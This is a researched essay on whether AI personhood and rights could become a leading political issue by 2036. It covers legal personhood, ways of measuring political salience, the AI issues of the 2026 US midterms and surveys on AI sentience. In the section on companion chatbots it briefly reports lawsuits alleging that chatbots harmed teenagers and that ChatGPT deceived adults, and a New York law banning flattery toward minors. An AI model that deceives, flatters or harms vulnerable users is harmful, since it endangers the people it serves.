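# Could AI Personhood and Rights Dominate Public Politics Within a Decade?

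## What would it mean for AI rights to dominate politics?

AI rights are legal entitlements that AI systems would hold themselves, such as protection from harm, the right to own property or the right to vote. AI systems currently have no such rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that lawmakers and courts have classed them as objects wherever they have ruled on the matter. Some politicians have nevertheless taken up the issue. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in June 2026, and that legislators in several US states have moved to prohibit AI personhood.

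Whether the legal and moral status of AI systems could become a leading issue in public politics by about 2036 depends largely on what "AI personhood" and "dominating politics" mean. A statute letting an AI system hold a bank account and a constitutional amendment giving it the vote would both create "AI personhood", but the amendment would be much more controversial. "Dominating politics" could mean dividing the public or ranking as its top concern. Gun control bitterly divides Americans, but almost none of them call it the country's main problem.

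### Personhood comes in parts

Legal personhood is the recognised capacity to hold rights and duties in a legal system. The rights include owning property, suing, opening a bank account and speaking freely, according to Brakel, who opposes AI personhood and writes for the think tank Future of Life Institute. The duties include paying taxes, keeping contracts and answering for negligence.

Lawyers disagree about whether these items come as a package. In a 2015 case that the Nonhuman Rights Project brought in New York, the judge wrote that the law sorts entities in a "simple, binary, 'all-or-nothing' fashion". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) instead treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community can take apart and reassemble for each kind of entity. On this view, an AI system might face sanctions without having the vote, or sign contracts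 without anyone first settling whether it is conscious.

Historical examples support the view of personhood as a bundle of rights that can be granted separately. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) gives the example of women, who were natural persons in law but long lacked the political rights of men. Married women often lacked property rights too. New York passed a law letting them own property in 1848, and according to Brakel the Netherlands did so only in 1956. The judge's remark fits a court that must decide whether a claimant may come before it at all, but a legislature can grant as many or as few rights as it likes.

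So we need to state each time which rights we mean. A narrow bundle covers property, contracts and lawsuits, roughly what companies have, and a wide one adds free speech and the vote. Brakel calls these "thin" and "thick" personhood and places companies firmly in the thin group. That is a little too neat for the United States, where the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision protected companies' independent political spending as speech. The vote is a cleaner dividing line. It also sharply raises the stakes for everyone else, because an operator can copy an AI system thousands of times overnight, and "one person, one vote" assumes that nobody can mass-produce voters.

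### Useful persons and deserving persons

Kinds of personhood differ in why they are granted as well as in their width. Legislators create juristic personhood for practical reasons. A company can own a factory and answer for its debts because that arrangement is convenient, not because anyone claims the company has earned it. Natural-type personhood rests on the belief that the entity deserves rights in itself, as humans do. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes who can act from who ought to matter. Alexander and colleagues say that law *constitutes* juristic persons and *recognizes* natural-type ones. A parliament can create a company and later abolish it, but a human being has a claim to be treated as a person even before their birth is registered.

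Whether a person is natural or juristic does not determine how wide their bundle of rights is. A wife in New York in 1840 was a natural person with a narrow bundle, and a large American company today is a juristic person with a fairly wide one.

Rivers show how easily people mistake legal personhood for moral standing. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017. Leibo and colleagues describe the law as a practical way to govern a river that local Māori regard as an ancestor. Alexander and colleagues go further and deny that the river is the person. On their account, the person in such cases is an organisation, tied to a group of humans, with rights and duties concerning the river. There is a similar dispute over ships. Under maritime law, authorities can arrest a vessel and a claimant can sue it, which Leibo and colleagues treat as a model for AI systems whose owners have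 died or vanished. Alexander and colleagues reply that suing a thing only gives a court authority over absent or unknown owners, and that the thing acquires no standing.

Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, bears on only one of these routes, natural-type personhood. A limited company can be registered as a legal person without being sentient, so the case for juristic AI personhood can depend entirely on whether it would help assign responsibility. Chesterman thinks it would not, at least for now, because if a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could send crash victims to collect damages from a machine that owns nothing. The case for natural-type personhood depends on the system having some property that makes it matter for its own sake. Sentience is the usual candidate, though some philosophers would accept rationality or autonomy.

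Leibo and colleagues reject this division as a relic of the search for essences, because they think communities confer all personhood, including that of humans. They may be right philosophically, but the division still matters in politics because one kind of demand is easier to give up than the other. Someone who wants AI systems to have company-like status to fix a liability problem can drop the idea if a better insurance scheme comes along, but better insurance wouldn't address the concern of someone who believes a system can suffer. The public may not separate the two kinds of argument either. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* notes that people often take inner attributes to be a requirement for legal personhood, although legal systems have not agreed on any such condition. A technical bill about registering AI systems as companies could therefore start a fight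 about consciousness that its sponsor never intended.

### Welfare protection without rights

AI welfare means the interests that an AI system would have if things could go well or badly for it. A legislature can protect such interests without making the system a legal person. Cruelty statutes, for example, punish an owner who beats a pet dog, even though the dog is legally an object (one of the examples that Alexander and colleagues use). The owner has the duty, a prosecutor enforces it, and the dog has no legal claim of its own. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI systems, such as a ban on training methods that would cause distress in any system able to feel it.

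AI rights differ from welfare protections in who holds the entitlement. If an AI system has a right against harm, someone can go to court on its behalf, much as guardians do for a river. Because the same protection can take either legal form, support for "protecting AI from mistreatment" in a survey is weak evidence of support for AI rights. An AI system could also have rights without having any welfare to protect. For example, a system with no inner life could be a legal person and hold a bank account, even though nobody could mistreat it.

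### How pollsters and scholars measure attention

Political salience is the amount of attention and weight that voters, parties, legislators and the media give an issue, as distinct from what they think about it. The most demanding measure is a question that the polling company Gallup puts to Americans every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The questionnaire in Gallup (2026) marks it as open-ended, which means that people must come up with the answer themselves. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% in September 2026 named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. One per cent named the advancement of computers and technology, an entry wide enough to take in every worry about AI at once. (People may give more than one answer, so the figures add up to over 100%.)

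The share of respondents naming any economic problem in answer to this question reached 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis, and was down to 9% in July 2020. Gallup recorded immigration at 10% in January 2026, 20% in February and 14% in March, so a single month's reading proves little. The question can also be asked in other countries, and Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes how Gallup asked people in 107 countries about their own country's biggest problem.

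Other surveys ask people to rate each issue on a list, which produces far higher numbers because respondents can rate every issue highly. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led voters' priorities before the November elections. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*, 50% of registered voters called healthcare extremely important to their vote, and 29% said the same of climate change, which ranked last of 11 topics. On the open question a month earlier, 3% named healthcare, and 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change.

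Some pollsters limit how many issues respondents can pick. Rowland's *Poll* describes an October 2026 survey in which voters had to pick three issues from a list of 21, and 46% included inflation. KJZZ's *Poll* (2026) covers another October survey, in which 63% put prices and inflation among their top three problems and 39% put them first. Different weeks, samples and wording explain part of the gap between those figures and Gallup's 13%, but the format explains much of it. A finding that some share of the public considers AI rights "very important" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else respondents could have chosen.

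Surveys cover only the public. Researchers usually measure legislators' attention by counting bills, hearings and enacted laws. Bills take the least effort, since a single member can file one, whereas a hearing takes up a committee's time and a law needs a majority. For the media, researchers count stories over a period, and it matters whether coverage persists after the event that prompted it. The obvious measure of conflict between parties is the distance between their supporters' positions, but supporters can also differ in how much importance they give an issue. In the survey that Rowland describes, 30% of Republicans and only 6% of Democrats picked illegal immigration as a top issue.

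### Guns: fierce division, few mentions

American gun policy shows how much these measures can differ. *Majorities Favor Stricter Gun Laws, Assault Rifle Ban* (Brenan, 2026) reports that in Gallup's latest figures, 56% of adults want stricter laws on gun sales and 54% want to ban assault rifles. According to *Gallup* (2026), from the news site FingerLakes1, 89% of Democrats, 54% of independents and 16% of Republicans support stricter laws, a gap of 73 points between the parties. For the first time in Gallup's series, more Republicans want to loosen the laws (31%) than to tighten them.

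Disagreement over gun laws reflects a wide gap between the parties more than an even split among the public. *Gun Policy* (Newport, Neman and Fufunan, 2026), a Stanford synthesis of national surveys, found no question on which more than 15% of adults wanted looser laws. The dispute is mostly between people who want stricter laws and people who would keep the current ones.

Guns also affect many people's daily lives. According to *Gallup*, 43% of adults have a gun in their household, and 40% worry at least somewhat that they or a relative will become the victim of a mass shooting. Yet fewer than 1% named guns in response to Gallup's open question in any month from March to September 2026, and nobody did in June. About 1% named abortion.

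The example shows that an issue can divide the parties about as deeply as any other and still rank below prices and immigration, so dividing the parties would not be enough to make AI personhood dominate politics. Karlyn Bowman, a public-opinion scholar whom Rowland quotes, says the national debt gets less attention than prices because people feel price rises directly, while an abstract issue does not enter their daily lives. For most voters, the legal status of software is more abstract than either guns or debt. It could become less abstract if many of them grew attached to particular AI systems.

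### Four levels of salience

We can't answer whether AI rights will be a big issue without defining "big." The scale below has four steps, each with a test that an observer could apply to the United States without settling anything about machine consciousness. Observers in other countries could use the nearest national equivalents.

| Level | Description | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legislated on with little public notice | A legislature has held a hearing or passed a law on the status of AI systems; national media cover it only occasionally; fewer than 1% name it on the open question |
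| 2 | A recurring public controversy | National media report on the dispute in most months of a year; pollsters repeat questions about it; national politicians take public positions |
| 3 | Among the five most contentious national issues | The main parties take opposed positions, and the gap between their supporters is among the five widest in a broad national survey of issues |
| 4 | Dominant | At least 10% name it on the open question, averaged over six months, or at least three in ten voters call it the top problem in an election-day poll |

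The thresholds are conventions that a reader could reasonably move, but they sort current issues sensibly. In Gallup's figures for April to September 2026, only the government, inflation, the economy in general and immigration meet the 10% test, with immigration averaging exactly 10%. The war in the Middle East averages about 5%. The election-day test gives similar results. Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump* reports the Associated Press poll of voters on 3 November 2026, in which about four in ten called the economy the country's most important problem and three in ten named the state of democracy. Guns, with their 73-point gap, are a natural candidate for level 3 but fall far short of level 4.

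Level 3 is the hardest to verify because the surveys above rank issues by importance, so analysts have to infer how contentious each issue is. A wide gap between parties is a fair proxy, but it would miss a dispute that splits each party evenly, as AI personhood might. A survey asking people which issues divide the country most would then be better evidence.

Only disputes about the status of AI systems count towards these levels. Voters' anger about data centres or lost jobs adds to the salience of AI in general, which is a much larger subject. Disputes about status count whichever side is winning. A national campaign to outlaw AI personhood would raise the issue's salience, just as a campaign to grant it would, so AI rights could in principle dominate an election in a country where no AI system has rights.

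### Ten years from when?

"Within a decade" can mean either the calendar decade from now to the end of 2036 or the ten years after the first digital mind is created. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. If the first one appears in 2040, a forecast about the ten years after it doesn't cover any of the years through 2036. If it appears in 2031, only about half of those ten years fall before the end of 2036.

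Treating the chance within ten years of the first digital mind as the chance by the end of 2036 can make a forecast several times too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AI rights a 40% chance of reaching level 3 within ten years of the first digital mind. She puts the chance that such a mind exists by the end of 2036 at 25%, and since it would probably arrive late in the period, she halves the 40% to allow for the missing years. This contributes 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%. If no digital mind exists by then, she puts the chance of level 3 at 10%, which contributes 0.75 × 0.10, or 7.5%. Her forecast for 2036 is therefore 12.5%, less than a third of the original 40%.

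In this example, the larger share comes from worlds without any digital mind. This can happen because voters respond to what they believe about AI systems, and they can believe that a chatbot suffers when it does not. They could also fail to recognize a real digital mind. There is no agreed test for machine experience, so the first digital mind could appear, and the decade that follows it could begin, without anyone knowing.

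## Which questions about AI have become mainstream political issues?

AI became a campaign issue in the United States in 2026, although very few voters called it the country's main problem. The AI question that most moved voters was whether to allow data centres near their homes. State legislatures passed laws on chatbots that befriend children, and rival AI lobbies spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races. The most prominent of these disputes reached level 2 on the four-level scale. None of them was about the legal or moral status of AI systems.

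### How much voters cared about AI

When Gallup asked an open question about the country's main problem, no more than 1% of respondents named the advancement of computers and technology in any month from March to September 2026. The share was below 1% in four of those seven months.

The Pew Research Center got a similar result when it asked people to name, in their own words, the one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, which covered 3,554 adults, 2,779 of them registered voters, from 6 to 12 July. Among registered voters, 29% gave an economic answer, 9% named government ethics and reform, and 7% named immigration. Pew listed every answer that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI was not among them.

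In the same survey, people said which party they agreed with on 12 policy areas. On AI, 22% said the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither. The next-highest figure for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit. Because about half the public agrees with neither party on AI, AI as a whole can't be at level 3, though either party could still become closely identified with the issue.

Polls closer to the election produced bigger numbers, mostly because they asked about data centres by name. An NBC News poll in October, discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), found that 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in exit polls called data centres a major factor in their vote. Even more voters said the same of government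 corruption and the cost of living, at roughly nine in ten for each.

International figures are older and less specific. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the economy, work, governance and safety were the leading concerns across 107 countries. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country from March to October 2025, according to Axios. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, according to the Central Statistics Office. Yet 57% of Irish adults named economics or affordability as a top issue, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026). Some of them may have been thinking of electricity bills. Irish opinion may also have changed since the interviews, which ended before the American backlash of 2026.

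### Campaign money ran ahead of public interest

AI companies and their critics both treated the midterms as a contest over regulation. Much of their money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation. It and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave all of the $25 million that the main committee raised in the first quarter of 2026. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) reports a lower fundraising total of over $75 million, and spending of $23.5 million by June. Even the group's own figure is below the $200 million that the cryptocurrency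 industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent in 2024, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website.

The AI company Anthropic funds the opposing network, Public First Action. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), Leading the Future supports candidates who favour one national framework for AI, while Public First Action wants states to keep their authority over AI. Public First Action also wants legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a requirement that developers of advanced AI tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Neither set of aims covers the status of AI systems.

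The most expensive clash was in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Fortune (2026) reports that pro-safety super PACs spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote without heavy spending from any AI company, then promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. The spending may have helped make AI a higher priority for the candidates, but it did not win the seat for either side.

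All 10 other candidates whom Public First Action had backed by then won, though a group can get a good record by choosing likely winners. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found no clear cases of candidates winning or losing on AI alone. After Democrats won control of Congress in November, Chow wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that the pro-AI groups had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

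### Data centres and electricity prices

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems, were practically a non-issue in 2025, according to Reason. By November 2026, voters were deciding 41 ballot measures about them. Most proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Opponents of data centres won all but two by Reason's count, and all but one according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

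Survey researchers polled 1,000 American adults in August and reported in The Conversation that 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is about a third of the gap over gun laws.

Christian Britschgi, a Reason writer who favours data centres, thinks voters mainly fear higher electricity prices. The survey only modestly supports this. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, often water, 15% mentioned noise and other harm to their quality of life, and only 10% mentioned utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the companies behind it, so for some people, opposing a local data centre was also a way to oppose AI in general. The exit polls are consistent with this. CBS News found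 that voters who think AI does more harm than good, a majority of the electorate, opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expect AI to help society were more open to one.

It is less clear whether the issue decided any congressional race. In the August survey, 48% of data centre opponents planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for partisanship and ideology. But that doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, and most self-identified Republicans opposed them while still voting Republican. Britschgi concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He attributes this to candidates in both parties having turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to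 set them apart.

The ballot measures are better evidence of salience because voters were deciding only about data centres. The measures, along with President Trump's public support for construction and Democratic campaigns against it, put data centres firmly at level 2. The partisan gap is too narrow for level 3, though the issue reached level 2 in about a year.

### Children and companion chatbots

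Companion chatbots, which are programs designed to keep up a personal relationship with the user, became a political issue through the deaths of teenagers. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. In October 2026, eight states jointly sued OpenAI. According to Boston 25 News, they claim that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws.

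Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. The issue could therefore affect many families, although this figure measures use rather than concern.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed one of the broadest chatbot laws on 28 October 2026, six days before she faced re-election. It takes effect on 1 January. AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that operators must verify users' ages. With users under 18, a chatbot may not produce anything that could lead them to believe it "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". It also may not suggest that it has a personal relationship with them or offer "personal opinions". The law also bans flattery, sexually explicit material and encouragement to keep secrets. If a developer breaks the rules,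 the state attorney general can sue for damages, and penalties can include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

Critics of the law focus on its wording. Tech:NYC, an industry group, called it vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, questioned where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

New York's rule touches on machine sentience, but only as a matter of child safety. It doesn't settle whether any AI system has emotions. A developer would have to stop its chatbot from telling a 15-year-old that it has emotions, even if the developer believed that it did.

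Chatbot laws also have support in both parties. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon all passed restrictions in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*. In September, California's governor signed a law that makes chatbot developers assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. Child safety is therefore at level 2. Level 3 looks harder to reach for child safety than for data centres, because hardly any politician campaigns in favour of letting chatbots befriend children.

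### Jobs

Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. No single event explains the rise. Only 1% named unemployment or jobs in response to Gallup's open question in September 2026, so the worry hasn't yet become a belief that the country is short of work.

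Legislators have mostly avoided the question of AI replacing workers. Connecticut's main AI act, which the governor signed on 27 May 2026, includes rules on automated employment decisions that came into force in October, and employers must tell workers and applicants when they are dealing with an AI system. In California, legislators worked on a "No Robo Bosses Act" that would forbid employers to rely on AI alone to fire or discipline someone. These measures govern how a company treats its current workers and applicants, but they would not help a call-centre employee whose whole department closes.

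AI's effect on jobs is at level 2, since pollsters ask about it repeatedly and states legislate on parts of it. It has the most obvious path to level 4. If many people lost their jobs within a year or two and blamed AI, their complaint would become part of wider worries about the economy, which regularly tops the list of national problems.

### Catastrophic risk and superintelligence

Some legislators worry about AI systems causing or assisting a disaster, such as a biological attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack. Others fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. The first group has had more success. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that require developers of large models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, and California's took effect on 1 January 2026. Illinois legislators then passed a version with an independent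 auditor, with what the Los Angeles Times describes as nearly unanimous support.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). On the same day, heads of technology companies were urging the United Nations to act. The bill is evidence that national politicians now take positions on superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence that Congress might ban it.

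The public seems receptive. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64% said superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and agreeing with a cautious statement in a survey takes no effort, so the figure is better evidence of which way opinion leans than of how strongly people hold it. Catastrophic risk had reached level 2 by autumn 2026, although politicians, company heads and donors did most of the arguing.

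### Washington against the states

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and he threatened to withhold some federal grants. Six months later, the Los Angeles Times found no sign that the White House had carried out either threat. Congress hadn't passed a national framework, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

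The order had some effect in Republican states. In Utah, a bill modelled on the New York and California laws stalled after the White House said in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed". Florida's House refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI "Bill of Rights", which would have protected people rather than AI systems, for example by giving parents control over their children's access to companion chatbots. The speaker said Trump wanted the federal government in charge. DeSantis, also a Republican, answered that the federal government wasn't acting.

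This dispute splits Republicans, and the 51% who agree with neither party on AI show little sign of having taken a side. National politicians argue about it in public, which is typical of level 2, but voters are far less interested in it than in data centres, so it sits between levels 1 and 2. It matters for AI rights because state legislators, some of whom have moved against AI personhood, will keep setting the rules on AI until Congress does.

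### What earlier surveys expected

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) provides an early baseline for public opinion. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the study in June 2018. Each respondent saw five AI governance challenges, drawn at random from a list of 13, and rated how likely each was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years and how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it.

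The four highest-ranked challenges were protecting data privacy, stopping AI-assisted cyberattacks, preventing surveillance from violating civil liberties, and stopping the spread of fake and harmful content online. Replacement of workers was on the list but ranked lower.

The respondents did fairly well at predicting legislation. The National Law Review describes a steady stream of state privacy laws in 2026, and new acts in Utah, Washington and Connecticut that help people identify AI-generated content. The catastrophe laws cover large-scale hacks, among other disasters. But the ranking was a poor guide to elections. None of the top four challenges became a central theme of the 2026 midterms. Data centres did, but they weren't on the list, and neither were companion chatbots.

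That failure came more from the list than from the respondents. They could rate only the issues the researchers had thought of, and in 2018 there was no ChatGPT and no AI building boom. AI rights was also missing from the list of 13. Its absence is weak evidence that it won't become important later, although most issues that researchers leave off a list never do.

Lawmakers misjudged the future too. Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024, aimed largely at discrimination by automated systems, and other states considered similar laws. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one. Forecasts over a few months were better. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November, only 6% included AI or data centres, against 93% for inflation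 and the cost of living. The staff were right about the order of national priorities, but their answers gave little indication of the 41 ballot measures.

### What the successful issues share

The issues that took off may have done so because they had identifiable human victims, harms that people could see close to home, and a company to blame. The entries in the table are judgements about whether each issue above meets those three tests. The table also includes discrimination by automated systems as an example of an issue that lost ground.

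| Issue | Level | Identifiable human victims | Cost close to home | Company to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 2 | Neighbours of a site | Water, noise, utility bills | Yes |
| Children and companion chatbots | 2 | Named teenagers | Within the family | Yes |
| Jobs | 2 | Some, though the cause is hard to prove | When a local employer cuts staff | Often the employer |
| Catastrophic risk | 2 | None so far | No | Yes |
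| Federal against state rules | 1–2 | No | No | No |
| Automated discrimination | 1 | Yes, but they rarely know it | Seldom visible | Yes |

Automated discrimination shows that an AI problem can have victims without becoming a mainstream political issue. An applicant rejected by a biased program has missed out on a job or a loan, and there is a company to hold responsible. But she usually sees only a rejection letter, so she has no reason to complain about AI. People who live near a data centre, by contrast, can hear its fans and know where the noise comes from.

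Catastrophic risk fits this explanation poorly, since it reached level 2 without a single identifiable victim. Prominent people issued warnings about it, and donors were willing to spend $19 million on one primary. Such backing can evidently substitute for victims up to a point, though catastrophic risk has moved voters less than data centres have.

AI rights has only one of the three features. Campaigners could blame a company for mistreating its AI systems, but the alleged victim would be the system itself, and most of the argument would be about whether it can be a victim. A chatbot's lack of legal standing doesn't raise anyone's electricity bill. The closest to a human victim might be a user who grieves when a company withdraws a companion chatbot, and that user could ask for better consumer protection without claiming any rights for the chatbot.

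Opponents of AI personhood can point to human victims, such as the people hurt in Chesterman's example of the self-driving car. California already bars a related defense. Since 1 January 2026, according to The National Law Review, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A politician could defend that rule in one sentence and name the person it protects, which makes a campaign against AI personhood easier to run at present than a campaign for it.

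## What does the public think about AI sentience and rights?

Most American voters oppose legal rights for AI systems. Support is several times higher when researchers ask about an AI system that can feel, and in 2024 about one in six American adults believed such a system already existed. Much less evidence exists on how much people care about the issue.

### Does the public think AI systems can feel?

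The Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit, has tracked opinion since 2021 through its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey covered 3,500 American adults across one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, and the institute reports margins of error of about three points. In 2021, people attributed more of a mind to AI systems, and showed more concern for the systems' welfare, than the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. Both measures rose in 2023.

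In the 2023 results, one in five adults thought some AI system was already sentient, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. Those answers are now more than three years old, and the 2021 wave came before ChatGPT's release.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on the next wave, which surveyed 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. Of these, 17% said that sentient AI existed, 45% said it didn't and 38% weren't sure. The drop from one in five could be due to chance. When asked whether sentient AI is possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% weren't sure. The institute ran another wave in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026).

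Survey estimates of belief in sentient AI also depend on where researchers find their respondents. Pauketat and her co-authors put the same questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Only 11% of them thought sentient AI existed, and 64% said it didn't. The Prolific sample was more educated and more liberal, and 64% had had a conversation with an AI system, against 29% in the main sample. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Much of the research on attitudes to digital minds relies on Prolific, so it may understate the wider public's concern for AI systems.

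Some survey questions reveal little about public opinion on AI because they group robots with other things. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68% of Americans agreed that non-human entities, "e.g., animals, nature, or robots", experience feelings. Respondents could have agreed because they think dogs have feelings, whatever they believe about robots.

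### When people expect machine experience

AI researchers and the public give similar forecasts of when AI systems will have subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 American adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a first-person perspective on the world, through perceptions such as sight or feelings such as pain. This is broader than sentience, because it includes systems that could see colours but felt nothing good or bad.

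Some respondents gave the probability that such a system would exist by a given date. The table shows the median answers.

| Date | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Other respondents named the year by which the probability would reach a given level. For a 50% chance, the median answer in both groups was 2050. Respondents could not answer "never", which may have made these dates too early. In a separate question, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and the median member of the public gave 25%.

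Respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that AI already had subjective experience, but the average was 12% because a minority gave much higher figures. Pauketat and colleagues report that the American public in the AIMS survey expects sentient AI within two to five years, much earlier than the results from Dreksler and colleagues suggest. Part of the gap is probably due to the wording, since AIMS respondents estimate a number of years, whereas Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities. But both questions are reasonable and the answers are some 20 years apart, so most respondents probably don't have a settled view.

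The public and the researchers also disagree about which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. A majority of researchers didn't think so for any task on the list. Some Americans already use chatbots for emotional support. As that becomes more common, people could conclude that chatbots have subjective experience or that a therapist doesn't need it.

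Both groups would give an AI system at least some moral consideration without proof that it had subjective experience. The median member of the public would want to be 67% confident first, and the median researcher 65%. Both groups put the chance that humans could recognise a system with subjective experience at 60%. A political dispute could therefore start before scientists settle whether AI systems have subjective experience.

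### More support for protection than for power

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how people should treat an AI system that the respondent was confident had subjective experience. Large majorities of both groups wanted it to have responsibilities, such as behaving honestly and answering for its actions. More people agreed than disagreed that it should receive respect, legal protection and the kind of care owners give their pets.

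Support was lowest for autonomy, for civil and political rights such as citizenship and the vote, and for the survey's "computing rights," such as maintenance and access to energy. Still, 49% of the public and 35% of researchers supported computing rights. This pattern fits the distinction between AI welfare and AI rights. People are more willing to support something like an animal cruelty law for AI systems than to let them vote.

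Both groups were far less supportive of protecting AI systems with subjective experience than of protecting animals or the environment. Support was closer to the level for protecting businesses. They were also divided over whether to protect these systems' welfare for the systems' own sake.

Many Americans would prefer that nobody build sentient AI. In the AIMS surveys, support for banning its development rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. In the survey by Dreksler and her co-authors, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed.

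But when the same survey asked about a government ban, only 31% of the public agreed and 41% disagreed. Public support for a ban in 2024 was therefore 66% or 31%, depending on the survey. The two surveys used different terms, and AIMS leaves people with no opinion out of its percentages, so it would be unwise to treat either figure as the public's settled position.

### What voters said in 2026

The clearest recent result comes from Noble Predictive Insights, which polled 2,585 people from 1 to 4 June 2026. The Center Square's *Americans reject legal rights, 'personhood' for AI* (2026) reports that 77% of registered voters thought AI should always be treated as a tool under human control. Another 11% thought advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% weren't sure.

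Noble runs the poll for The Center Square, a news service. For a national poll in April 2025, Noble recruited registered voters through an opt-in online panel and text messages, then weighted Republicans, Democrats and independents separately, according to Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). Opt-in panels can miss people who rarely go online, but that is unlikely to explain a majority of 77% to 11%.

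The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports similar views in a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters. In that survey, 59% strongly agreed and 11% somewhat agreed that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and that nobody should design them to deserve it. Another 17% weren't sure and 13% disagreed.

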